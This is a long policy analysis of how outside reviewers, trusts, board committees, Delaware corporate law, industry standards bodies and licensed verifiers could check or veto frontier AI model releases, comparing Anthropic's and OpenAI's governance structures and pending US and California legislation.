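OpenAI keeps its authority over training and release whatever the four assessors conclude. The public argument since November has been about access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four can read employees' conversations on the company's internal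 Slack. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

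OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The company linked the assessments to the White House Accord in its announcement. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI has met the Accord, but not that it has met Altman's pledge.

The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access. An employee who notices something odd can usually ask the colleague who knows about it. Apollo's researchers have four claims to examine, and they could examine all four well without hearing about a problem outside them. OpenAI's defence is reasonable for a pilot, and its next agreements will show whether OpenAI meant it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what both companies promised, even though it also excludes model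 architecture.

### An outsider's reading of a threshold

METR's November report on Anthropic is an example of what deep access can produce. METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, in a project that began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI's own contribution to the research explained most of the change. After seeing both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, METR said that the public one understated the acceleration, which nobody could have established from that version alone.

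METR also cautioned that the speed-up might be confined to tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look better. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also thought from reading the report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. She presented this as her own opinion. It resembles the dispute in the invented case, because an outsider with good evidence read a threshold differently from how the developer had last applied it. In February, Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, though by November it had much more capable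 models.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied publicly to METR's report on the day it appeared, though Anthropic had no legal duty to respond. He wrote that many of the report's conclusions matched his own and that the company would soon publish an analysis of "where we stand against our Responsible Scaling Policy", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He did not say that the threshold had been crossed, and under the current arrangements Anthropic will decide that question itself.

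### A profession of auditors

All of this depends on contracts that each developer negotiates separately, so two assessors with similar titles may have seen very different things. Brundage and colleagues, more than forty authors including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, want a profession of auditors with common standards. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions.

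The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- *AAL-1* corresponds to the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The auditor still depends heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- *AAL-2* requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
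- *AAL-3* and *AAL-4* require auditors to take still less on trust. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

An auditor would check a company's claims, then compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Auditors could set their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the company's chosen tests. The company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. The final report would include the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would read the whole report, while the public might see a summary or a redacted version.

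Brundage and colleagues' proposal goes well beyond the audits in the White House Accord, which may leave a disputed threshold outside the auditor's job. Under the proposal, the auditor could repeat the biological-weapons trial with better prompts and report that the developer's claim was wrong. Readers could also see from the assurance level how much the auditor had relied on the developer's own data.

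Brundage and colleagues warn, however, that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, and new releases and serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews. By this reasoning, the annual audits in Illinois's Senate Bill 315 would be too infrequent on their own for a developer that releases several models a year.

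### When the developer releases anyway

This position is hardest to defend when a reviewer finds the risk unacceptable and publishes that finding in time, but the developer still releases the model on schedule. Customers may leave, employees may resign, and lawyers may later use the report in court. None of this would undo the harm if the model then helped someone make a weapon.

A defender can say that few companies would dare to release a model after such a warning. Reviewers can also be wrong, and a mistaken veto can keep a safe and useful model off the market, whereas a mistaken report embarrasses the developer and loses it some sales. The defender can add that governments read published reports and can act when they are alarmed enough, as the American order against two Anthropic models showed. This last argument concedes part of the position, though, because it relies on somebody else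 having the power to block a model.

There is little evidence of how developers would respond to a reviewer's objection. None of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports found unacceptable risk, and CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent led to repairs rather than a dispute about release. The May review came closest to such a dispute. If METR had had to judge Anthropic's argument about automated research before the release of Opus 4.6, with only the company's evidence, it would probably have disagreed in public. Anthropic might then have waited or released the model anyway, but it never faced that choice because METR reported three months after the release.

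Earlier reviews would therefore make the position much stronger. But METR needed about 11 weeks of data for its November report, and the developer in the invented case plans to release in two weeks. A law could require developers to wait until the reviewer has published. That would in effect give the reviewer a temporary hold on the release, though she would have no say over the final decision.

Better evidence of delay comes from a body with formal power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that oversees the company, twice formally requested that the company delay a model. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it had met no pushback when it used its authority. The committee's requests for more information also delayed other models. Little is known about when or why it stepped in, and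 its members are directors of OpenAI's own nonprofit rather than outside reviewers. But they could delay a release without first persuading the public.

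## The case for giving outsiders power inside the company, and what corporate law allows

A company's directors can stop a release without a new statute or a regulator, because the managers work for them. People who hold the third position want to use that power by writing overseers into the company's governing documents, which set who elects the directors and which decisions need whose approval. They would choose overseers who gain nothing when the company makes more money. These overseers could act without first alarming customers or investors, and could use evidence that is too dangerous to publish.

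The difficulty is that the company writes its own governing documents and can often amend them. How serious this is depends on its share classes and on the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both incorporated.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests. Its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In an ordinary public benefit corporation, the stockholders still elect the directors, so they may replace a board that sacrifices too much profit. To address this, Anthropic let someone other than the stockholders elect most of its directors.

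In 2023 Anthropic amended its charter, the founding document a corporation files with the state, to create a class of shares called Class T. Only the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds these shares, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They carry no right to profits, but they let the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it could elect rose in stages as time passed and the company raised money. The trust chose one director out of five in late 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were now a majority of the board, in a statement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston.

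The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The Just Security contributor who wants binding oversight of AI companies also thinks an oversight body should choose its own members, but from open nominations and without the company's involvement.

Four seats on the trust were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They know a good deal about running institutions and advising governments, but none made a career in AI safety.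 The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment and gave stockholders a way to end it, since a large enough supermajority could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from the trust's early days, objected that the company had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust agreement also allows the company, and stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, to enforce the trust in court. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post, treated this as a possible loophole but reported an outsider's opinion that it matters only if the trustees break the trust's rules.

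Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that judged Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of investors could still terminate Anthropic's trust.

Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public and redrew the arrangement. Its first confidential draft left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added a single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. The public filing of 26 October divides power as follows:

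- *Class A* is the stock on sale to the public. However many Class A shares exist, together they never have more than 49.9% of the vote on general matters.
- *Class F* has the other 50.1%, and elects every director whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If most of them cannot agree, the share follows the split among Class A holders.
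- *Class T*, now also a single share, still elects a majority of the board and has no expiry date.
- *Class E* gives employees votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.
- *Class N* goes mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, and has no vote except where the law requires one.

The founders' share makes it harder for outside investors to get rid of the trust because it had cost them money, since they can no longer assemble a majority on general matters. But thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, those who can overrule it include the executives whose decisions it is supposed to check. The executives would need the employees' support, which is a real obstacle, especially if the employees who have pledged most to charity care most about the mission.

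This may change when the founders leave. Lichtenberg explains that Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days, and Class E expires with it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, a common defence against takeovers. The trust would be far stronger after that, but the founders could run the company for many years first.

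### What the trust can do about one release

If the developer in the invented case had Anthropic's structure, the trustees could not order it to delay the disputed release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

The trustees could still urge the board and the company's leaders to postpone the release, since Anthropic gives the trust a role in advising them. They could also ask for an external review of the company's risk report. If those steps failed, they could replace the directors they had elected. That would not stop the release directly, because the new directors would have to examine the evidence, decide that the reviewer was right, and instruct management to wait. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive either, according to NDTV Profit's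 *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, although a board it has chosen could.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. If a committee member hears about the dispute early, that probably helps the reviewer more than if a trustee does, because the full board can halt a release by an ordinary vote. But directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so they must judge the reviewer's evidence for themselves rather than take orders from the trust that elected them.

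### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman because they had lost confidence in him. They had a great deal of formal power and, as members of a nonprofit's board, no duty to increase profits. Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable equity campaigned for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, assured worried clients that this could not happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could happen there.

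The episode shows that a legal power achieves little when the staff and the largest investor refuse to accept its use. A veto over releases may meet less resistance, because employees who would resign to save a chief executive might well accept a delayed model, particularly if some of them shared the doubts about it.

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have challenged the change in court, let it proceed after OpenAI made a set of commitments. Delaware recorded these in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission,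 not the stockholders' financial interests.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require stronger safeguards for the company's models, or halt their release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and see the same information as its directors.

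That last clause about thresholds would decide the hypothetical case, because the developer's only defence is that its model falls below the threshold. A committee with these powers could accept that finding and still block the release indefinitely. This is effectively a veto, and it is much stronger than any power Anthropic's trustees hold.

The committee's independence therefore matters more. At the time of the reorganisation, three of its four members also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The undertakings required only that, within a year, the Foundation have two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on that board. Unlike Anthropic's trust, which holds no such stake, the Foundation received about 26% of the company, so blocking a release can reduce what it has to spend on charity.

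The outside reviewer also has no right to bring her evidence to the committee, which might hear only the developer's account of the dispute. Just Security criticises the committee for failing to stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution, some from former employees. The committee's decisions are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it approved those features, objected to them or never considered them.

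OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general may not be permanent. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. OpenAI would still have to persuade two elected officials. Anthropic has made no comparable promise to a government about its trust.

### Power given by contract

Microsoft and OpenAI tried a third method. Their partnership included a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, to approve the most capable models before either company deployed them. The board reviewed GPT-4 before its public release in 2023. Microsoft was an outsider to OpenAI's decision, but it had invested billions in OpenAI and wanted GPT-4 for its search engine, Bing.

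Microsoft did not always wait for the board's approval either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India before the board had cleared the model. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that some small trials had used an early version. Each company could have held the other to the agreement, but both wanted the product to succeed.

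OpenAI and Microsoft's other arrangement concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Originally, OpenAI's board alone decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI systems. OpenAI could therefore have denied its biggest investor access to a system by declaring it AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first.

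This was a rare case of a developer letting outsiders overrule its own finding about what a model could do. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons would need much the same procedure. But the panel's verdict governed money and intellectual property, and gave nobody the power to stop a release.

The two companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever its technology achieves, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, so the panel seems to have little left to decide. The Deployment Safety Board does not appear in either the 2025 or the 2026 announcement, and it is unclear whether the board still approves anything.

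Companies often renegotiate contracts, and these changes may have been sensible business. They also show why a contract between two companies gives the public little security, because the companies can agree to remove an outside check once both find it inconvenient.

### What Delaware lets a board give away

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board, except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Under this rule, boards often delegate to managers and committees and follow experts' advice, but they can take the power back when they dislike the results. A promise to obey an outsider is different because the directors would have to follow the outsider's decision even when they thought it wrong.

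The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, ruled on such a promise in February 2024. Ken Moelis had signed an agreement with his investment bank, Moelis & Company, shortly before it went public in 2014. The agreement required the board to get his written approval before making 18 kinds of decision, which together covered nearly everything a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster decided that the agreement was an arrangement for governing the company rather than an ordinary commercial contract. He held that the approval rights restricted the board's judgment too much and so violated section 141(a). He also observed that Moelis could have lawfully obtained most of what he wanted by putting it in the charter, or by taking a single "golden share" with special voting rights.

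The ruling alarmed lawyers, since many investors held similar agreements. Within months the legislature added section 122(18) to the statute, effective August 2024. A corporation may now agree with its current or prospective stockholders to restrict its own actions, or to obtain the consent of "one or more persons or bodies" before it acts. Such a contract cannot contain anything that would be unlawful in a charter. The section covers only contracts with stockholders in that capacity, so it does not cover a charity or research institute that owns no shares.

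In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The company could have lawfully adopted the same terms by another route, so the agreement was at most voidable, meaning it stood unless someone challenged it in time. The court did not decide whether the agreement had violated section 141(a), so Laster's reasoning remains a serious warning about contracts that section 122(18) does not cover.

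Directors also have fiduciary duties, which no contract of this sort removes. They must inform themselves properly before they decide (the duty of care) and act in the interests of the company and its stockholders rather than their own (the duty of loyalty). Courts generally leave honest, informed business decisions alone, even ones that turn out badly. But the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Paramount v. QVC* (1994) that a board cannot bind itself by contract to breach its duties. A director bound by an outsider's veto might therefore argue that obeying it would ruin the company and so breach those duties.

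Public benefit status weakens that argument. The directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose. The law protects an informed and disinterested decision about that balance unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A board could therefore give up revenue to prevent a biological attack with little risk of losing a lawsuit. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they were not told.

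But this status allows a board to be cautious without requiring it to be. A board that released the disputed model could say that it too had balanced the interests, pointing to the patients and businesses the model would help. The people put at risk cannot sue over that balance. Only stockholders can, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

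### A veto for a non-profit institute

Suppose an AI developer is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its directors want to require approval for every major release from a non-profit institute that owns no shares. They could give the institute this power through a contract, a clause in the charter or a special share.

With a *plain contract*, the company promises not to release a model above a stated capability level without the institute's written approval. The directors can sign this quickly because they don't need to ask the stockholders. They could also defend it as an ordinary commercial restriction, since lenders forbid borrowers to sell important assets without consent and are not thought to be running the company. The veto covers one type of decision, whereas Moelis had a say in 18. But an AI developer makes its money by releasing models, and the institute would be judging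 the company's central business decision for as long as the contract lasted. A court could reasonably find that this is governance, in which case section 122(18) would not save the contract.

The directors could fix much of this by selling the institute a single ordinary share and signing the contract with it as a stockholder. They could also sign with an existing stockholder and name the institute as the body whose consent the company needs, since the section does not require that body to own stock. After the Supreme Court's ruling, even a contract of doubtful validity becomes harder to challenge over time, because someone who waits years to object may lose the right to do so. A later board could still negotiate a way out, or break the contract and pay damages.

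A *charter clause* fits within the exception in section 141(a). The board must propose it, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. Section 102(d) allows charter terms to depend on a decision by an outside person or body, so the clause could forbid a release until the institute had certified the model. It would probably survive a lawsuit. But the board and the same majority could later repeal it, and the institute would have no vote. The company could require a 90% majority for repeal, but that would protect the clause only while holders of more than 10% of the votes opposed repeal.

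The clause also needs careful drafting because Section 141(a) imposes the board's duties on anyone who exercises its powers under the charter. If the clause made the institute a substitute for the board, the institute's staff might owe duties to the developer's stockholders. A right only to refuse consent is safer, because the board still decides whether to seek a release.

The company can issue the institute a *special share*, the only share in its class. It pays no dividends and carries a vote only on releases. If the charter already lets the board create new classes of preferred stock, the directors can issue this share without a stockholder vote. Venture capital investors hold comparable rights in many start-ups, where a sale of the company needs the separate consent of the preferred stockholders.

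The main advantage is that the institute would then have a vote on its own removal. Under section 242(b)(2), a charter amendment that would harm the special rights of a class generally needs that class's approval, and the institute would be the only shareholder in its class. A known way around this is for the developer to merge into a new company whose charter contains no such share. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a class's right to vote on a merger that would remove its rights, because the terms of its stock expressly covered changes made by merger. The institute's lawyers should insist on the same wording, and on a clause barring the company from buying back the share.

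A stockholder that does not control the company may usually vote as it pleases. A 2025 amendment defines control, for conflicts of interest, as a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the directors, or at least a third of the votes combined with managerial authority. An institute with one share and a veto has none of these, so it could probably refuse a release for the public's benefit without having to show that the refusal served the other stockholders.

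The special share would most likely survive a legal challenge. A well-drafted charter clause would be nearly as safe, but stockholders could undo it more easily. A contract with an institute that owns no stock is the weakest of the three. No Delaware court has ruled on a veto over AI releases, so none of this is certain.

The Legal 500 advises founders to settle control in the charter before going public, and cites Cloudflare, whose founders ended up in the Court of Chancery after trying to add such control seven years later. A listed developer that gave an institute a veto would be taking power from investors who bought their shares before the veto existed, and some of them would probably sue.

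Anthropic already has a special class of share, Class T, held by a trust that takes no profits. Delaware law would probably have let the company attach a veto over releases to Class T, but Anthropic chose to give the trust seats on the board instead. There are good reasons to prefer directors, who can weigh the whole business and hear from the staff, to trustees who see the evidence only when something has gone wrong. But the trust cannot stop a release because of that choice, and Anthropic could still change it.

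## The case for an industry body or licensed private verifiers

A law could make every developer answer to the same private body, whereas a special share with a veto binds only the company that issues it. Supporters think such a body would also work better than a government agency because it could match developers' salaries for engineers, raise money from fees instead of waiting for Congress, and replace its tests as soon as they went out of date. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) says the $15 million budget of CAISI, the American government's testing centre, is too small to assess models systematically. It adds that developers release models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

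The private body would still need government backing, because it could not force developers to join on its own. Supporters disagree about whether there should be one body for the whole industry or several licensed ones that compete for clients.

### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

Those who want a single body usually point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

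Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA drafts the rules, but the SEC must publish most of them for comment and approve them before they take effect, which can take up to 240 days. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms. If they find a serious breach, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a panel, usually a hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. A firm that loses can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

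FINRA has power because membership is compulsory, so an expelled firm generally has to leave the business. Large firms also take lesser penalties seriously. In 2021, the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation.

FINRA, though, mostly judges how firms behave and seldom judges what they sell. Its closest equivalent to approving a release is its review of public share offerings, in which the banks must usually submit the terms of their pay and wait until FINRA has no objection. FINRA checks whether those terms are fair, not whether the shares are a good investment. An AI body that tested models before release would be judging the product itself, so FINRA's history offers little evidence of how well that would work.

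### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other companies, and it grades what the team finds. It doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.

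INPO cannot close a plant. Its influence comes partly from embarrassment among peers and partly from two outside institutions. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can shut a plant down.

The commission's role was clear at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much success. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept in the control room. A harsh INPO report the next year helped push out the company's top executives. Joseph Rees, who described the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought INPO had done a great deal for safety but depended on the commission's backing.

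AI developers have a similar reason to police each other, since a disaster caused by one model could bring harsh rules for every company. But most electric utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing a neighbour's engineers how they ran a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. They also have no regulator equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can license and close plants.

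### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed that the United States create a standards body for advanced AI, modelled on FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Its funding would probably come mostly from the industry, and he wants it to be enough to attract first-rate staff and pay for computing power.

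The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Models that scored lower, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests relevant to national security, including tests for cyber and biological dangers and signs of deception. It might update the tests every quarter at first. Developers would help design them, but the body should eventually write its own tests that developers have not seen, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

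The arrangement would be voluntary at first, with developers sharing models "up to 30 days before release". Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

Nobody could block a release while the scheme was voluntary, but once it became compulsory, a failed test would keep a model off the American market, which amounts to a veto. Hassabis does not explain who would act against a developer that released a model despite a failed test, who would hear appeals, or who would decide that the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If developers have a large say in that last decision, they could keep the scheme voluntary for years.

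He also sets no default rule. In the invented case, the developer plans to release its model in two weeks. "Up to 30 days" sounds like a maximum, so the developer could hand the model over now and still be following the proposal. If the body had not finished repeating the biological-weapons trial by the release date, the proposal does not settle whether the release could go ahead or would have to wait.

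In addition to a release test, Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. Competition law makes it hard for companies to arrange this alone, but courts have often protected securities bodies from antitrust suits over rules that the SEC supervises. An AI body with a similar supervisor might get similar protection, which is one of the better arguments for having a supervisor.

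The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the idea, and Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). TechCentral also noted that Hassabis had not explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Exclusion from the American market would put some pressure on a Chinese company that sells there, but very little on one that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

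Within days, the White House was reviewing a plan of this type, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). The Accord that Trump signed in September was much weaker, because it did not make membership compulsory or have an agency like the SEC approve the companies' standards.

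Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts in government, would divide the work that Hassabis gives to one body. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define what counts as safe. Developers would fund shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. A single multi-year agreement would cover both the developers' funding and the evaluators' access to models, including those in internal use, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Nguyen and colleagues would also rather certify a developer's processes and monitoring than a particular model at one point in time, because models change so quickly. That is sensible given how poor the tests are, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that each model must pass tests before release.

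### Licensed verifiers that compete

Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who had doubted the strength of Anthropic's trust, developed the main alternative, "regulatory markets", with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed it in 2019 and returned to it in 2023. The government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its requirements, but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that missed the target.

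Under this scheme, a developer would need at least one regulator to accept it in order to operate lawfully, so a developer that one regulator turned away could try another. A single refusal would therefore block a release only if the law stopped the developer from switching or required the other regulators to respect the refusal.

A weaker version is before Congress. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which included independent verification organizations. In July they put one part of the draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

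The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two kinds of outside checks. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier's standard, which covers internal use as well as release, would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds.

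The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and a new under secretary at the Commerce Department simultaneously, so the developer could not soften a report before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it would address any recommendations, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that was enough. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to file a supplemental report.

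If the reviewer in the invented case were such a verifier, she could report that the model had crossed the biological-weapons threshold and recommend the stronger safeguards. The developer could file its answer on the fourteenth day and release the model that afternoon. The bill sets penalties for failing to answer but none specifically for rejecting the advice, though it requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The reviewer could not suspend the model herself. If she concluded that it posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk, she would have to refer it within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could suspend it.

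Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier's refusal does not block a release. Sexton complains that neither federal text requires anyone, private or public, to decide before release whether to block a model.

### What California enacted

California's governor signed two laws on outside checkers on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations and procedures for suspending them. Designated organizations must report each year on their methods, their funding and any changes to their governance. The act explicitly does not require a developer to hire one, or to undergo an audit, "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" a model (statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). A developer that does hire a verifier can therefore release its model whatever the verifier concludes.

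An early version of the bill included a stronger scheme, which legislators later dropped. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in court, as the history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. This would still have been certification in the sense used earlier, because developers would not have needed a certificate to release a model.

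The second law, AB 1405, prohibits anyone from selling or carrying out an audit of compliance with California's AI laws from January 2029 unless they have registered with the state. Auditors must avoid financial and business ties that would compromise them, and the state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the digest of the final version, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions only a ban on taking such a job during the audit. The digest does not describe any power over releases.

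Both laws may still be useful, because a legislature that later wanted to make verification compulsory would have a list of qualified verifiers to draw on. However, the registry does not have to open until 2029.

### One body or several

A single body would probably be cheaper overall, because it would build one set of testing systems and train one group of biologists and security specialists, whereas four competing verifiers would each need their own. But if the single body wasted developers' fees, they could not switch to another.

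It is harder to judge whether a single body or competing verifiers would make better use of expertise. Few people can test these models well, and splitting them among rival firms could leave each firm short of somebody it needs. But a single body's mistakes would affect every model. In the invented case, a single body that tested without good prompts would have passed the model, as the developer did, and there would have been no second verifier to get the stronger answers. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification and was the source of California's SB 813, likes the FRONTIER Act because competing verifiers can improve their methods without Congress fixing one method in law. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for similar flexibility. A single standards body could also revise its tests, as Hassabis intends, though it would face less pressure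 from rivals with better ones.

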